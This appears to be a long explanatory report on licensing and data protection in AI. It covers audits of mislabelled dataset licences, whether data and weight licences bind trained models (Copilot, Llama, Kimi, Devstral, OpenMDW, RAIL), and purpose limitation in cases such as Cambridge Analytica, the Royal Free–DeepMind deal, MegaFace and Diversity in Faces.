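*Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measure, using an automated system to trace 3,612 datasets back through their sources. Of these, 2,852 had licence terms that seemed to allow commercial use, but only 605 still looked commercially usable after tracing. The system scores 18 kinds of legal risk, including personal data, limits on where a company may use the data, and the chance of a dispute over a model's output. Each dataset gets the worst score among its sources. A dataset with a correct licence can therefore fail because a source contains personal information, and the result doesn't measure how many people changed a licence.

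| Audit | What the researchers counted | Share affected | What put a case in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahari and colleagues, 2023 | 1,858 text datasets | 69–72% | No licence on the hosting or index site |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Words or hours in 3,916 datasets | 78–99.8% | A non-commercial restriction on any source |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 2,852 datasets that looked commercially usable | 79% | Too much legal risk of any kind after tracing |
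| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links from model to application | 35.5% | A conflict between the two licences |
| Laufer and colleagues, 2025 | 320,065 links from model to fine-tuned model | 15% | Any change of licence |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing*, 2026 | 4,077 models with permissive labels | 97% | No full licence text or no copyright notice |
| Jewitt and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label*, 2026 | 232,270 chains | 62.3% | No licence for at least one of the three parts |

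Adding these percentages would count many of the same datasets several times. Longpre and colleagues built on the 2023 sample, and Kim and colleagues took 612 datasets from it. The denominators also differ, even between two audits by the same team. *Don't Trust the Label* covers fewer datasets, models and applications than *Permissive-Washing* but almost twice as many chains.

The figures also do not show that things are getting worse, which would require the same measurement on comparable samples at different times. The closest evidence of a trend suggests that missing licences have become less common. Mahari and colleagues found that between half and four-fifths of the datasets from the years before 2022 had no licence, against 12% of those from 2023. The share with non-commercial terms rose to 61% in 2023, from an average of 20% before, partly because the auditors treated OpenAI's ban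 on building competing models as a non-commercial licence.

### Laundering or carelessness

Several of these researchers call the loss of terms "license laundering", but they measured labels and did not ask uploaders why they chose them. Proving intent would require showing that someone knew the original terms. Access records might show that an uploader accepted a non-commercial licence before reposting the data, or a file's history might show that someone deleted the non-commercial clause and kept the rest of the description. The case would be even clearer if a company asked Stanford for commercial permission, was refused, and then trained on a relabelled copy of Alpaca.

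The pattern of missing licence labels suggests carelessness. In the 2023 audit, Hugging Face had no label for 79% of the datasets that allowed commercial use but for only 50% of the restricted ones, and nobody gains by hiding a permission. In a quarter of the 2026 chains with a licensed model, the application had no licence, though someone trying to launder a licence would be unlikely to leave that field empty.

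On Hugging Face, 122 restricted datasets were wrongly labelled as commercial, while only 3 commercial datasets had a restrictive label. This imbalance looks suspicious, but Mahari and colleagues attribute much of it to honest mistakes. Contributors often assume that the licence in a project's GitHub folder covers the data, when it covers only the code. Programmers commonly choose permissive licences for code, so this mistake would make the data look freer than it is.

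The design of the hosting sites probably contributes. GitHub organises projects as folders of files, and programmers are used to putting a licence file in the main folder. On Hugging Face, the licence is usually a line in the page that describes the model or dataset, so an uploader can declare one without opening its text. Fine-tuning software often writes that page. Laufer and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models' descriptions were marked as automatically generated. A condition can get lost this way without anyone deciding to drop it, but none of the audits shows how many wrong labels began like this.

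Books3 is harder to excuse. It circulated with an MIT licence label, although the books came from the pirate library Bibliotik and their authors had not licensed them. Anyone who knew the source had good reason to doubt the label. The documentation of the Pile, which included Books3, named Bibliotik, so the permission was false but the origin was not hidden. A company that reads such documentation and still relies on the label comes closer to laundering than an uploader who picks the wrong licence from a menu.

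### Attempts at repair

One remedy is to give developers better records. Mahari and colleagues published a tool that filters datasets by licence and can exclude text generated with OpenAI's models. It also produces a summary of sources and terms that developers can pass on with a new collection. This helps with datasets that volunteers have already checked, but people upload new ones much faster than anyone can check their histories.

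Kim and colleagues at the South Korean company LG automated the search for a dataset's sources and licence terms. Their program starts at the dataset's web page and repeats the search for each source it finds until there are no more. One dataset had 16 layers of sources. In a test on 216 datasets, the program's lists of sources matched the correct lists by 81% on average, against 64% for lawyers working alone. Each dataset took the program 53 seconds and cost $0.29, compared with 40 minutes and $207 for a lawyer.

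Mistakes can accumulate, though. If the program misses a source, it also misses everything that source draws on, and wrongly adding a source can ruin a dataset's score. LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, which describes the public service built on the program, says that lawyers also check the findings but that the service cannot guarantee accuracy.

A second tool, LicenseRec, suggests a new licence for an application or model whose current one conflicts with its sources. Jewitt and colleagues found at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications and 78% of those in models, whether or not anyone adopted it. The tool relies on the labels it receives, so it would not flag a commercial product built on a mislabelled copy of Alpaca. With the correct label it could flag the conflict, but no new licence for the product would supply the missing permission.

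Hosting sites could prevent some errors during upload. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licences of a model's sources next to its own and to warn of conflicts. Standard formats for such records exist, including SPDX and CycloneDX, but the researchers say no tool fills them in automatically. The large majority of models also don't list their training data, so a warning would be useless for them. The researchers recommend contracts or controlled access for owners who need their conditions to hold, since a label alone rarely survives reuse.

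EleutherAI, the group behind the Pile, led the creation of the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte text dataset designed to avoid material with doubtful licences. According to SoftwareSeni's *How AI Licence Risk Compounds Across Your Dataset, Model, and Application Stack*, the team checked the licences of individual works rather than relying on the licence of a whole collection. It accepted only sources in the public domain or under licences that meet the Open Definition, a standard that requires licences to allow any use, including commercial use. The team also excluded collections when it was not confident that the copyright owners had chosen the licence.

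These rules exclude Alpaca because its licence is non-commercial, and a relabelled copy because the new label didn't come from Stanford. They would also exclude a collection such as DataComp-LM, which was released under an open licence but consists of other people's web pages. This leaves a smaller and less varied supply of text, since most writers never attach an open licence to their work. The rules also can't catch every false claim, because a website may put an open licence on an article it copied from somewhere else. Many open licences require credit, so a developer who trains on the Common Pile has permission to use the text but still has to work out how to credit its authors.

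## Whether licence terms bind model weights and what is built from them

Even when a dataset is labelled with the right licence, that licence may not bind a model trained on the data. Stanford restricted Alpaca's training examples, and Meta restricted the weights Alpaca was built on. A data licence can affect a model only if it still has legal force after training, while a weights licence covers the model directly but may not be backed by a property right.

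### From the training data to the model

Suppose a photographer publishes pictures under the non-commercial licence CC BY-NC, and a company trains an image generator on them and sells subscriptions. The photographer can use the licence against the company only if copying the pictures for training required permission and the licence did not grant it. If the company instead bought a finished model from a university, the photographer must also show that the model is a copy or an adaptation of the pictures.

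Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes these licences, says in its guidance on AI training that the licence terms apply only where copyright law requires permission. If a US court finds the company's training to be fair use, the company needs no licence, so the ban on commercial use does not apply. The same is true in the EU if the general mining exception covers training, unless a court treats the non-commercial label as a valid opt-out. Britain has no mining exception for companies, so a company that trained there would probably need the photographer's permission.

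Creative Commons told creators in *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) that copyright law often permits training. A stricter licence is therefore a poor way to prevent it, and may only stop uses the creator would welcome, such as translation. In September 2026 the organisation reviewed its advice on choosing a licence and left it largely unchanged, but conceded in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* that licensing alone can't address all the challenges of AI. It is developing CC Signals, which will let people state how they would like AI developers to use their work and will rely on social norms instead of copyright.

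Where a company does need permission, the non-commercial term covers more uses than the other Creative Commons conditions. It applies to every use that needs permission, including copying that never leaves the company's servers. The duties to credit the author and share alike, and the ban on adaptations, apply only when someone shares the work or an adaptation publicly. Creative Commons' *Content mining* therefore says that, where the licence applies, people who mine data mainly for commercial purposes may not use material under a non-commercial licence. So if training needs permission, our photographer has a good claim against a company that trained the model itself.

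The claim is much weaker if a university did the training. The licence defines non-commercial use by what the use is primarily intended for, so an honest research project would probably qualify even if a company later bought the weights. For developers who want to be safe, Creative Commons gives the stricter advice that no stage should be for commercial gain, from copying the data to sharing the trained model. But it warns that this probably goes beyond what copyright law or the licence requires.

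Whether the photographs' licence terms bind a company that buys the weights depends largely on whether the weights count as an adaptation of the photographs. Under US law, an adaptation must be substantially similar to a particular original. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) think this will rarely be true of a model. Nobody can reliably measure how much one picture among billions shaped the weights.

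Memorised pictures are the exception, although courts in Munich and London have disagreed about when weights contain a copy. Creative Commons notes that the only current way to detect memorisation is to get the model to produce something substantially similar to the original. A photographer who did this could object to the company's copies of that picture, but could not rely on the other pictures in the dataset. Even one picture might be a serious problem for the company, because it can't delete a picture from the weights as it could from a folder.

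Share-alike terms raise the same difficulty. Szkalej and Senftleben point out in *Share Alike and ML* that many projects that build shared resources rely on these terms to prevent misappropriation. Wikipedia's articles, for example, have a share-alike licence, but if a language model isn't an adaptation of them, a company can train on them and keep the model closed. Creative Commons' cautious advice is that a developer who publicly shares a model based on share-alike material should use the original licence, but a developer who never releases the weights wouldn't have that duty.

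A dataset's owner can get round some of these problems with a contract. Before handing over the files, a university could make each user agree not to sell any model trained on them. The agreement could cover a model whether or not it is an adaptation of the dataset. However, it would bind only the people who accepted it, and US federal copyright law might override it.

### The Copilot case

Programmers have tried to enforce the licence terms of training data against a model's output. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, developed the paid coding assistant Copilot with OpenAI. They trained it on billions of lines of public code, including code from all public GitHub repositories. Much of this code has an open-source licence that requires each copy to keep the copyright notice and the licence text.

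Five anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022. They gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code almost word for word without the notices. By the time of the appeal, their complaint did not include an ordinary copyright infringement claim. It relied on two claims for breach of contract and on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms. Damages under section 1202 run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so losing could have been extremely expensive for a service with many users.

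On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected the DMCA claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). Judge Eric Miller reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never had the notices, so it doesn't remove them from an existing copy.

The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. The programmers also argued that the developers had stripped notices from the code before training, but the judges refused to consider this because the programmers had not properly raised it. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the opinion's remark that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." In an interview for the article, Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, pointed out that the judges had left open whether generating the code infringes copyright. Other programmers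 could therefore sue over the training copies, or bring the ordinary infringement claim that these programmers did not.

The contract claims are still before the district court. Duane O'Brien, the director of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, told Vaughan-Nichols that no court has yet decided whether the companies honoured the programmers' licences. If the programmers win on this point, a court could enforce a licence term on training data without a copyright claim, at least against a company that took the code directly from where its author had posted the licence.

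### Llama's move from research to business

Meta's Llama models are the best-known case of a licence on weights. Meta announced the first version, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023 under a non-commercial licence and decided case by case which researchers could have the weights. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people could then download the model without applying to Meta or agreeing to any terms.

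In March Meta sent GitHub DMCA takedown notices over projects that offered the model. The DMCA gives copyright owners a quick way to have a site remove infringing material, so Meta had to claim copyright in the model to use it. Henderson and Lemley report that the company eventually gave up, as copies multiplied and recipients started to contest the notices. No court ruled on whether Meta owned a copyright in the model.

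Meanwhile, the team behind Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, tried to respect Meta's restriction, as Stanford did with Alpaca. It published only the numerical differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to get the original weights from Meta and add the differences to them. These groups followed the licence even though this put them at a disadvantage, while people who used the leaked weights in products had never accepted it.

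On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. A company needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. This clause affected few companies, because a start-up that passed 700 million later could keep using Llama 2 without a separate licence. Meta also barred everyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve other large language models. It dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 a year later, but required developers to begin the name of any model they built from it with "Llama".

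### Whether Meta owned anything to license

A copyright licence is a conditional permission. Copying a protected program without permission is infringement, so users who break the conditions can be sued even if they never signed anything. American courts have enforced open-source software licences on this basis. But if nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and ignoring the licence's conditions isn't copyright infringement.

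Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States. U.S. copyright requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office refuses to register pictures or text if a machine determined their expressive content, even when a person wrote the prompt, because it considers prompts similar to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Developers choose a model's training data and method, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers that make up its weights. They add that weights work like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures.

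Instead of claiming copyright in the weights, a developer could claim it in the selection of training data or in the software that runs the model. The selection might be creative enough for protection, but taking more or less everything on the web is not, and protection for the selection wouldn't extend to the model. The software is probably protected, but many programs can run the same weights, so a competitor can use another one.

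Some lawyers in the industry share these doubts. Michael Dolan oversees legal matters at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. He says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works.

Ordinary software seems to be a counterexample. Programmers write source code, and another program turns it into the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copyright protects that version too, although no person wrote it directly and few people can read it. Copying a whole file of weights seems much like copying that version of a program. Henderson and Lemley answer that the ones and zeros translate something a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. Their answer is convincing for a model trained on a large part of the web, but less so for one that a small team has shaped with thousands of examples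 it wrote itself. Henderson and Lemley would probably regard the team's control over the weights as too indirect as well.

Other countries may decide differently. The EU, unlike the United States, has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but it's uncertain whether weights would count as a database.

### Contracts and strangers

Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract. People who download Llama from Meta's official pages have to click to accept the terms, and US courts generally enforce such agreements. But anyone can copy the files and post them elsewhere without the terms, and people who download those copies haven't agreed to anything. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Meta might sue the person who reposted the weights, but that person may be a student with no money, and Meta would have no contract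 to enforce against the company that profits from the weights.

The same difficulty arises when one developer modifies a model and passes it to another. If Meta owns copyright in the weights, a fine-tuned version is largely a copy of Meta's work, so the licence can also bind the second developer. If Meta has only a contract with the first developer, that contract does not bind the second.

Even an agreement with a direct user may be unenforceable in the United States. Contracts come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. The website Genius, for example, sued Google for copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of service. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected the claim because it was in substance an attempt to control copying. William Alsup, the judge in *Bartz*,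 went further in 2024, when the social network X sued a company for scraping X users' public posts. He ruled that X could not use standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to create a private copyright system.

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case they discuss themselves. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database of telephone listings. It held that the ban was valid even without copyright in the listings, because a contract affects only its parties. Several other appeals courts follow this ruling. Henderson and Lemley concede that such courts would almost certainly uphold a non-commercial term on weights against the usual form of the objection, although a court could still adopt Alsup's reasoning.

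A large company that clicks "accept" and then sells a product in breach of the licence therefore takes a real risk. Henderson and Lemley's argument is much more persuasive for people who never accepted the licence. They also think bans on competing models are the terms least likely to hold up in court, because judges dislike contracts that restrict competition and are unlikely to sympathise with AI companies that trained on other people's work without asking. By late 2024 developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce them.

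### What a new licence cures

Meta's July 2023 licence covered Llama 2, a newly trained model, but not the February weights. A company that had built a product on the leaked weights still had no permission from Meta. It could switch to Llama 2, or keep using the leaked weights in the hope that it had never needed permission.

Relicensing the same weights would have helped such a company more, but mainly for later use, because a new licence doesn't excuse earlier breaches unless the owner agrees to forgive them. The owner also can't give away other people's rights. Meta's permission to use Llama commercially was no defence against the authors who sued over the books in its training data. If Meta had allowed commercial use of the original LLaMA, people who wanted to sell Alpaca would still have faced Stanford's licence and OpenAI's ban on building competitors.

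### Looser and stricter terms

Developers have since both loosened and tightened their terms. Google replaced its restrictive Gemma licence with Apache 2.0 when it released Gemma 4 in 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also began with a custom licence that restricted some uses, but it has released its more recent models under the MIT licence, according to TechTarget. Competition may be one reason. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's restrictions were becoming a liability now that developers had good alternatives.

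Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has tightened its licence terms. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes the licences of its Kimi models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with one added condition that a business prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, a company that sells access to models running on its own servers must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 if the company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months.

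The French company Mistral was stricter still with its coding model Devstral 2 in December 2025. The licence gives no rights to a company whose global revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. This limit also covers modified versions, even if the company gets them from someone else. Whether Mistral can enforce it in that case depends on whether copyright protects the weights, because the company may never have dealt with Mistral.

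These revenue limits come close to the new-terms view. Researchers and small firms can use the model for free, and large businesses have to negotiate once they make money from it. But the payments go to the model's developer, and none of these clauses gives anything to the people whose work was in the training data.

Doubts about copyright matter much less for permissive licences. A company that downloads a model under the MIT licence can use it whether or not copyright covers the weights. The Linux Foundation has tried to remove the remaining uncertainty with OpenMDW 1.1, a licence released in May 2026. It covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets in whatever the developer publishes, so users don't have to work out which of these apply. Nvidia has adopted it in place of its own wording.

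OpenMDW has one term that could affect the owners of training data. Anyone who sues over copyright or patent infringement by the model loses the right to use it, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them. A publisher that found its books in a model would have to stop using the model before suing, or at least accept that it had lost its licence. When the Open Source Initiative's reviewers discussed the licence in August 2026, the programmer Landley (2026), in *For Approval*, objected that someone who sues might have a valid claim. If the weights have no copyright and the publisher never agreed to the terms, this threat may be weak too.

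### Restrictions on harmful use

Many developers use licences that restrict what people may do with a model as well as who may profit from it. These licences, often called Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), forbid uses such as harassment, disinformation and unsupervised medical advice. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face. The share under RAIL grew from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, helped by Stable Diffusion's use of such a licence.

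The share of models under licences with use restrictions was about half as large the next year. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covered 1.7 million models, of which nearly 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had licences with use restrictions and 61.5% had open-source licences. The number of models with use restrictions still grew, from 41,700 to roughly 78,000. The two studies may have classified licences differently.

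Neither study measured whether users obey the restrictions. The 2025 study, which supports such licences, calls the tools for checking this "severely lacking". A developer can scan public code to see who uses a model, but the code rarely shows whether they use it to deceive people. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account.

Henderson and Lemley think courts would view licence terms against harmful uses more favourably than bans on competition, because they protect the public and have less to do with copying. But they would prefer legislatures to ban those uses directly. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued websites that used altered open models to make fake sexual images of real people. The models' makers had prohibited this in their licences but had not sued anyone.

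A statute can also give force to a licence. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, obliges certain AI providers to put hidden labels in generated content and to require licensees to keep the labelling function working. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This duty comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on who owns the weights.

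### Which rulings would settle it

For terms on training data, courts must first decide whether commercial training needs permission. If US appeals courts or the EU Court of Justice rule that it doesn't, non-commercial licences will have little effect on AI developers in those places, except through contracts. If they rule that it does, the licences will bind the companies that do the training, but it will still be unclear whether they bind companies that receive finished weights. The clearest test would be a case in which a company sold a model that a university had trained on CC BY-NC pictures, in good faith, for research. The company would have copied nothing during training, so the court would have to rule on whether the model itself is an adaptation of the pictures.

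Testing a licence on weights would require a different kind of case, one in which the defendant never accepted the terms. Moonshot, for example, might sue a large hosting company that had taken Kimi K3 from an unofficial copy and ignored the revenue limit. The judge could not rely on a contract and would have to decide whether copyright protects weights. If it does, the licence would bind anyone who receives or modifies the model, wherever they got it. Otherwise, developers would have only their contracts with direct users, and no one would know how enforceable those are until the US Supreme Court chose between the approaches in *ProCD* and *Genius*.

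Developers have good reason not to bring such a case. A loss would weaken every restrictive licence on weights, and a win on a contract claim could help websites enforce their own terms against the same companies for scraping. The case that leads to a ruling may therefore be brought by a developer that has little to fear from scraping claims and is losing a lot of money to a rival that hosts its model.

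## Personal data collected for research or care

Copyright and contracts protect whoever owns a photograph, a dataset or perhaps a model. The people in the photograph also have rights under data protection law, which covers information about any identifiable living person. These rights apply regardless of who owns the file or who agreed to its terms. A company that isn't bound by a dataset's licence can therefore still have obligations to the people in the data, because every organisation that decides why and how to use personal data has to justify its own use.

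### What purpose limitation requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart contain a rule called purpose limitation. An organisation must state why it collects personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. For example, a clinic that weighs patients to calculate doses may not hand the figures to a company that sells diet plans. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on its link to the old one, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, what harm might follow and what safeguards are in place. If it isn't compatible, the organisation needs new consent or a law that permits the use.

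The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for scientific research. Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for research as compatible with the original purpose, provided the researchers apply safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where they can. Researchers may also keep the data for longer, and can refuse to erase data if doing so would seriously impair their work. They still need a legal basis for the processing, and an additional one for health data.

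The relaxation helps a hospital pass records to a research project, but it creates no presumption that a company may build a product from data gathered for research. The company has to show that its purpose is compatible or ask people for consent again. This is close to the continuity view, but much depends on where research ends.

### Whether commercial research counts

Commercial research can count as scientific research in both the EU and Britain. The GDPR's passage on privately funded research is in its preamble, which is not binding on its own, while Britain has written the point into statute. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* quotes the definition in section 67 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. Under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations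 2026* (2026), the definition took effect on 5 February 2026, as did section 68, which lets people consent to an area of research when scientists can't yet specify every purpose.

A company that tests whether blood results can predict kidney disease would probably meet the British definition of research. Running the finished program for paying hospitals is a service, not research. Training the model that goes into the product falls between the two, and the Act doesn't specify whether it counts as research. The Act's meaning of research also differs from the one in British copyright law, where the exception for text and data mining excludes work done for a commercial purpose.

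The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. William Fry's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes the aim as reducing barriers to innovation. The Commission's definition of scientific research would have stated that a project may also further a commercial interest. The EU's data protection bodies supported a single definition but, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, wanted to move the reference to commercial interests into the preamble because, in their view, such interests shouldn't determine what counts as research.

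The governments in the Council of the EU then dropped the definition in their first draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later Council text brought back a definition based on principles, including independence, a contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. A product team whose managers decide what it may publish could struggle to meet that definition. In June 2026 the GDPR amendments were still before the Council, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The latest compromise had also deleted a clause that would have let AI developers rely on their "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, the existing GDPR applies.

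### The personality app and Cambridge Analytica

In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app for academic research. The next year he founded a company, Global Science Research (GSR), and adapted the app for a project with an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook was about to stop apps from collecting data on users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. According to a 2019 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Kogan's app could still collect this data because it was already on the platform.

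Facebook later said the app had been presented as "a research app used by psychologists". GSR paid people a few dollars to take a personality survey and connect their Facebook accounts. The FTC alleged that about half of them at first refused to connect, and were then assured that the app would not download their names or other identifiable information. It did collect their Facebook IDs, which lead to a named profile. Kogan's terms allowed GSR to sell the data, although Facebook's rules prohibited this.

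About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have received data on up to 87 million people. Nearly all of them were friends of participants and had never seen any terms. GSR used the survey answers and Facebook "likes" to train a model that predicted personality. It then applied the model to the friends and supplied scores matched to American voter records.

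Kogan carried the app over from his research, along with its access to friends' data and the trust people place in psychologists. He told his university that he had kept its research data separate from GSR's work, so the common description of this as the sale of academic data isn't quite right. He had also rewritten the app's terms for commercial use, but that didn't help the friends, because nobody showed them the terms.

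Facebook removed the app after a newspaper report in December 2015, asked the parties to delete the data and accepted their written assurances. In March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times reported that copies might still exist, and Cambridge Analytica closed two months later. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law that then applied. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over a wider set of privacy failures. That year, three years after the 2016 US election, the FTC also ordered Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, to destroy the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. Kogan accepted a similar order.

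### The Royal Free's patient records

The Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs a London hospital, signed an agreement on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of the AI company DeepMind. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* reports that the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial patient records, with identifiable information on people treated in the previous five years. DeepMind used the records for Streams, an app that warns clinicians when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury. Streams applied a standard NHS formula and used no machine learning.

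The hospital trust shared the records to test an app that clinicians weren't yet using, and most of the patients would never need a kidney alert. The trust nevertheless argued that it had shared them for direct care, for which the NHS usually relies on implied consent. On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients about the use of their data in the test (Wired-Gov, *Royal Free*, 2017).

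The ICO imposed no fine and made no finding against DeepMind. The trust signed a formal undertaking to make changes, and according to Allen & Overy's *UK ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, Streams could continue to use the data. A separate review, which IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* describes as independent, concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law because it was a "processor", an organisation that handles data on another's instructions. The hospital was the "controller", which decides the purpose and so carries most of the responsibility.

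DeepMind had promised never to link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 it announced that the Streams team would join Google, its parent company, and hospitals moved their contracts to Google the following year. Critics called this a broken promise. Google replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. This was a fair legal answer, because the app's purpose had not changed and a controller may choose a new processor. But DeepMind had reassured patients about who would hold their records as well as what they would be used for, and purpose limitation does little to protect expectations about who holds the data.

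Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of the 1.6 million patients. The Court of Appeal refused to revive the claim in December 2024, because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim to represent them all. By then Google had announced the end of Streams.

### Faces from Flickr

Flickr, a photo-sharing site, long encouraged its users to publish under Creative Commons licences. In 2014 researchers from Yahoo, which owned Flickr, and other institutions released a collection of about 100 million such photos and videos. The University of Washington used part of it to build MegaFace, a public test for face recognition programs. In *MegaFace*, Harvey (2021) counts 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people in the dataset, from 3.3 million photographs. The licences of 69% of the photographs prohibited commercial use.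 The licences of all the photographs required credit, which the dataset did not give.

Unlike the photographers, the people in the pictures had not chosen a licence. A Creative Commons licence covers copyright, so a parent who chooses one does not waive the child's privacy. A New York Times investigation, reproduced in IGPA's *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, found two children in MegaFace whose mother had put family pictures on Flickr after joining in 2005. She had almost forgotten the account.

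The university offered the MegaFace dataset for research, and face recognition companies advertised their MegaFace results. Harvey lists download requests from Google, Huawei, Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces. These requests don't prove that anyone used the pictures in a product. The university stopped distributing the dataset in June 2020, saying that the MegaFace challenge was over. By then other groups had made at least three new datasets from it, including one for recognising faces in low-resolution images such as security footage.

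IBM took nearly a million photographs from the same Flickr collection for Diversity in Faces, released in January 2019 with measurements of each face. IBM hoped that a more varied dataset would make the technology fairer, because most face datasets contained too many light-skinned men. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr photos were scraped to train facial recognition software* (2019) reports that neither the photographers nor their subjects had expressly agreed to this. Greater fairness is a good reason to build such a dataset, but it doesn't replace the subjects' consent. According to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), IBM said the project was for research, not commercial purposes. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but this didn't affect copies that others had already downloaded.

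People in the photographs sued under an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before they collect face measurements. In the complaint against IBM (Docket Alarm, 2020), the plaintiffs asked the court to make the company "claw back" the data from everyone who had received it. The two sides agreed to end the case before any court ruled on that request (Inside Privacy, *What the Diversity in Faces litigation means for biometric technologies*).

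Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset, won their cases in October 2022 because the judge found that too little of their conduct had taken place in Illinois. Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022) notes that both companies had evaluated the dataset and decided not to use it. Google won a dismissal in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint and Google settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. No judgment in these cases decided whether a research purpose excuses the company that receives such a dataset.

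### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) tested how well withdrawing a dataset works as a response to complaints, based on 946 papers that cited one of three face or person recognition datasets. Two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, were online until April 2019. Microsoft had built MS-Celeb-1M from pictures of well-known people, and a researcher at Duke University had made DukeMTMC from campus surveillance video of about 2,000 students.

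Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the relevant papers and found that those published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample is representative, the totals would be roughly 270 and 370. Some of these projects probably began before the withdrawal, since research can take a year or more to be published. But the data were also easy to find, because the original MS-Celeb-1M was still on two file-sharing sites and five derived datasets still offered its images.

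Models trained on the pictures spread further than the pictures themselves, and kept fewer of the original conditions on use. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, of which 20 were still available. Microsoft had limited the dataset to non-commercial research, but only three of the projects repeated that limit. The other 18 used licences that allow commercial use. The researchers did not establish how many companies used these models, and called their evidence on commercial use tentative.

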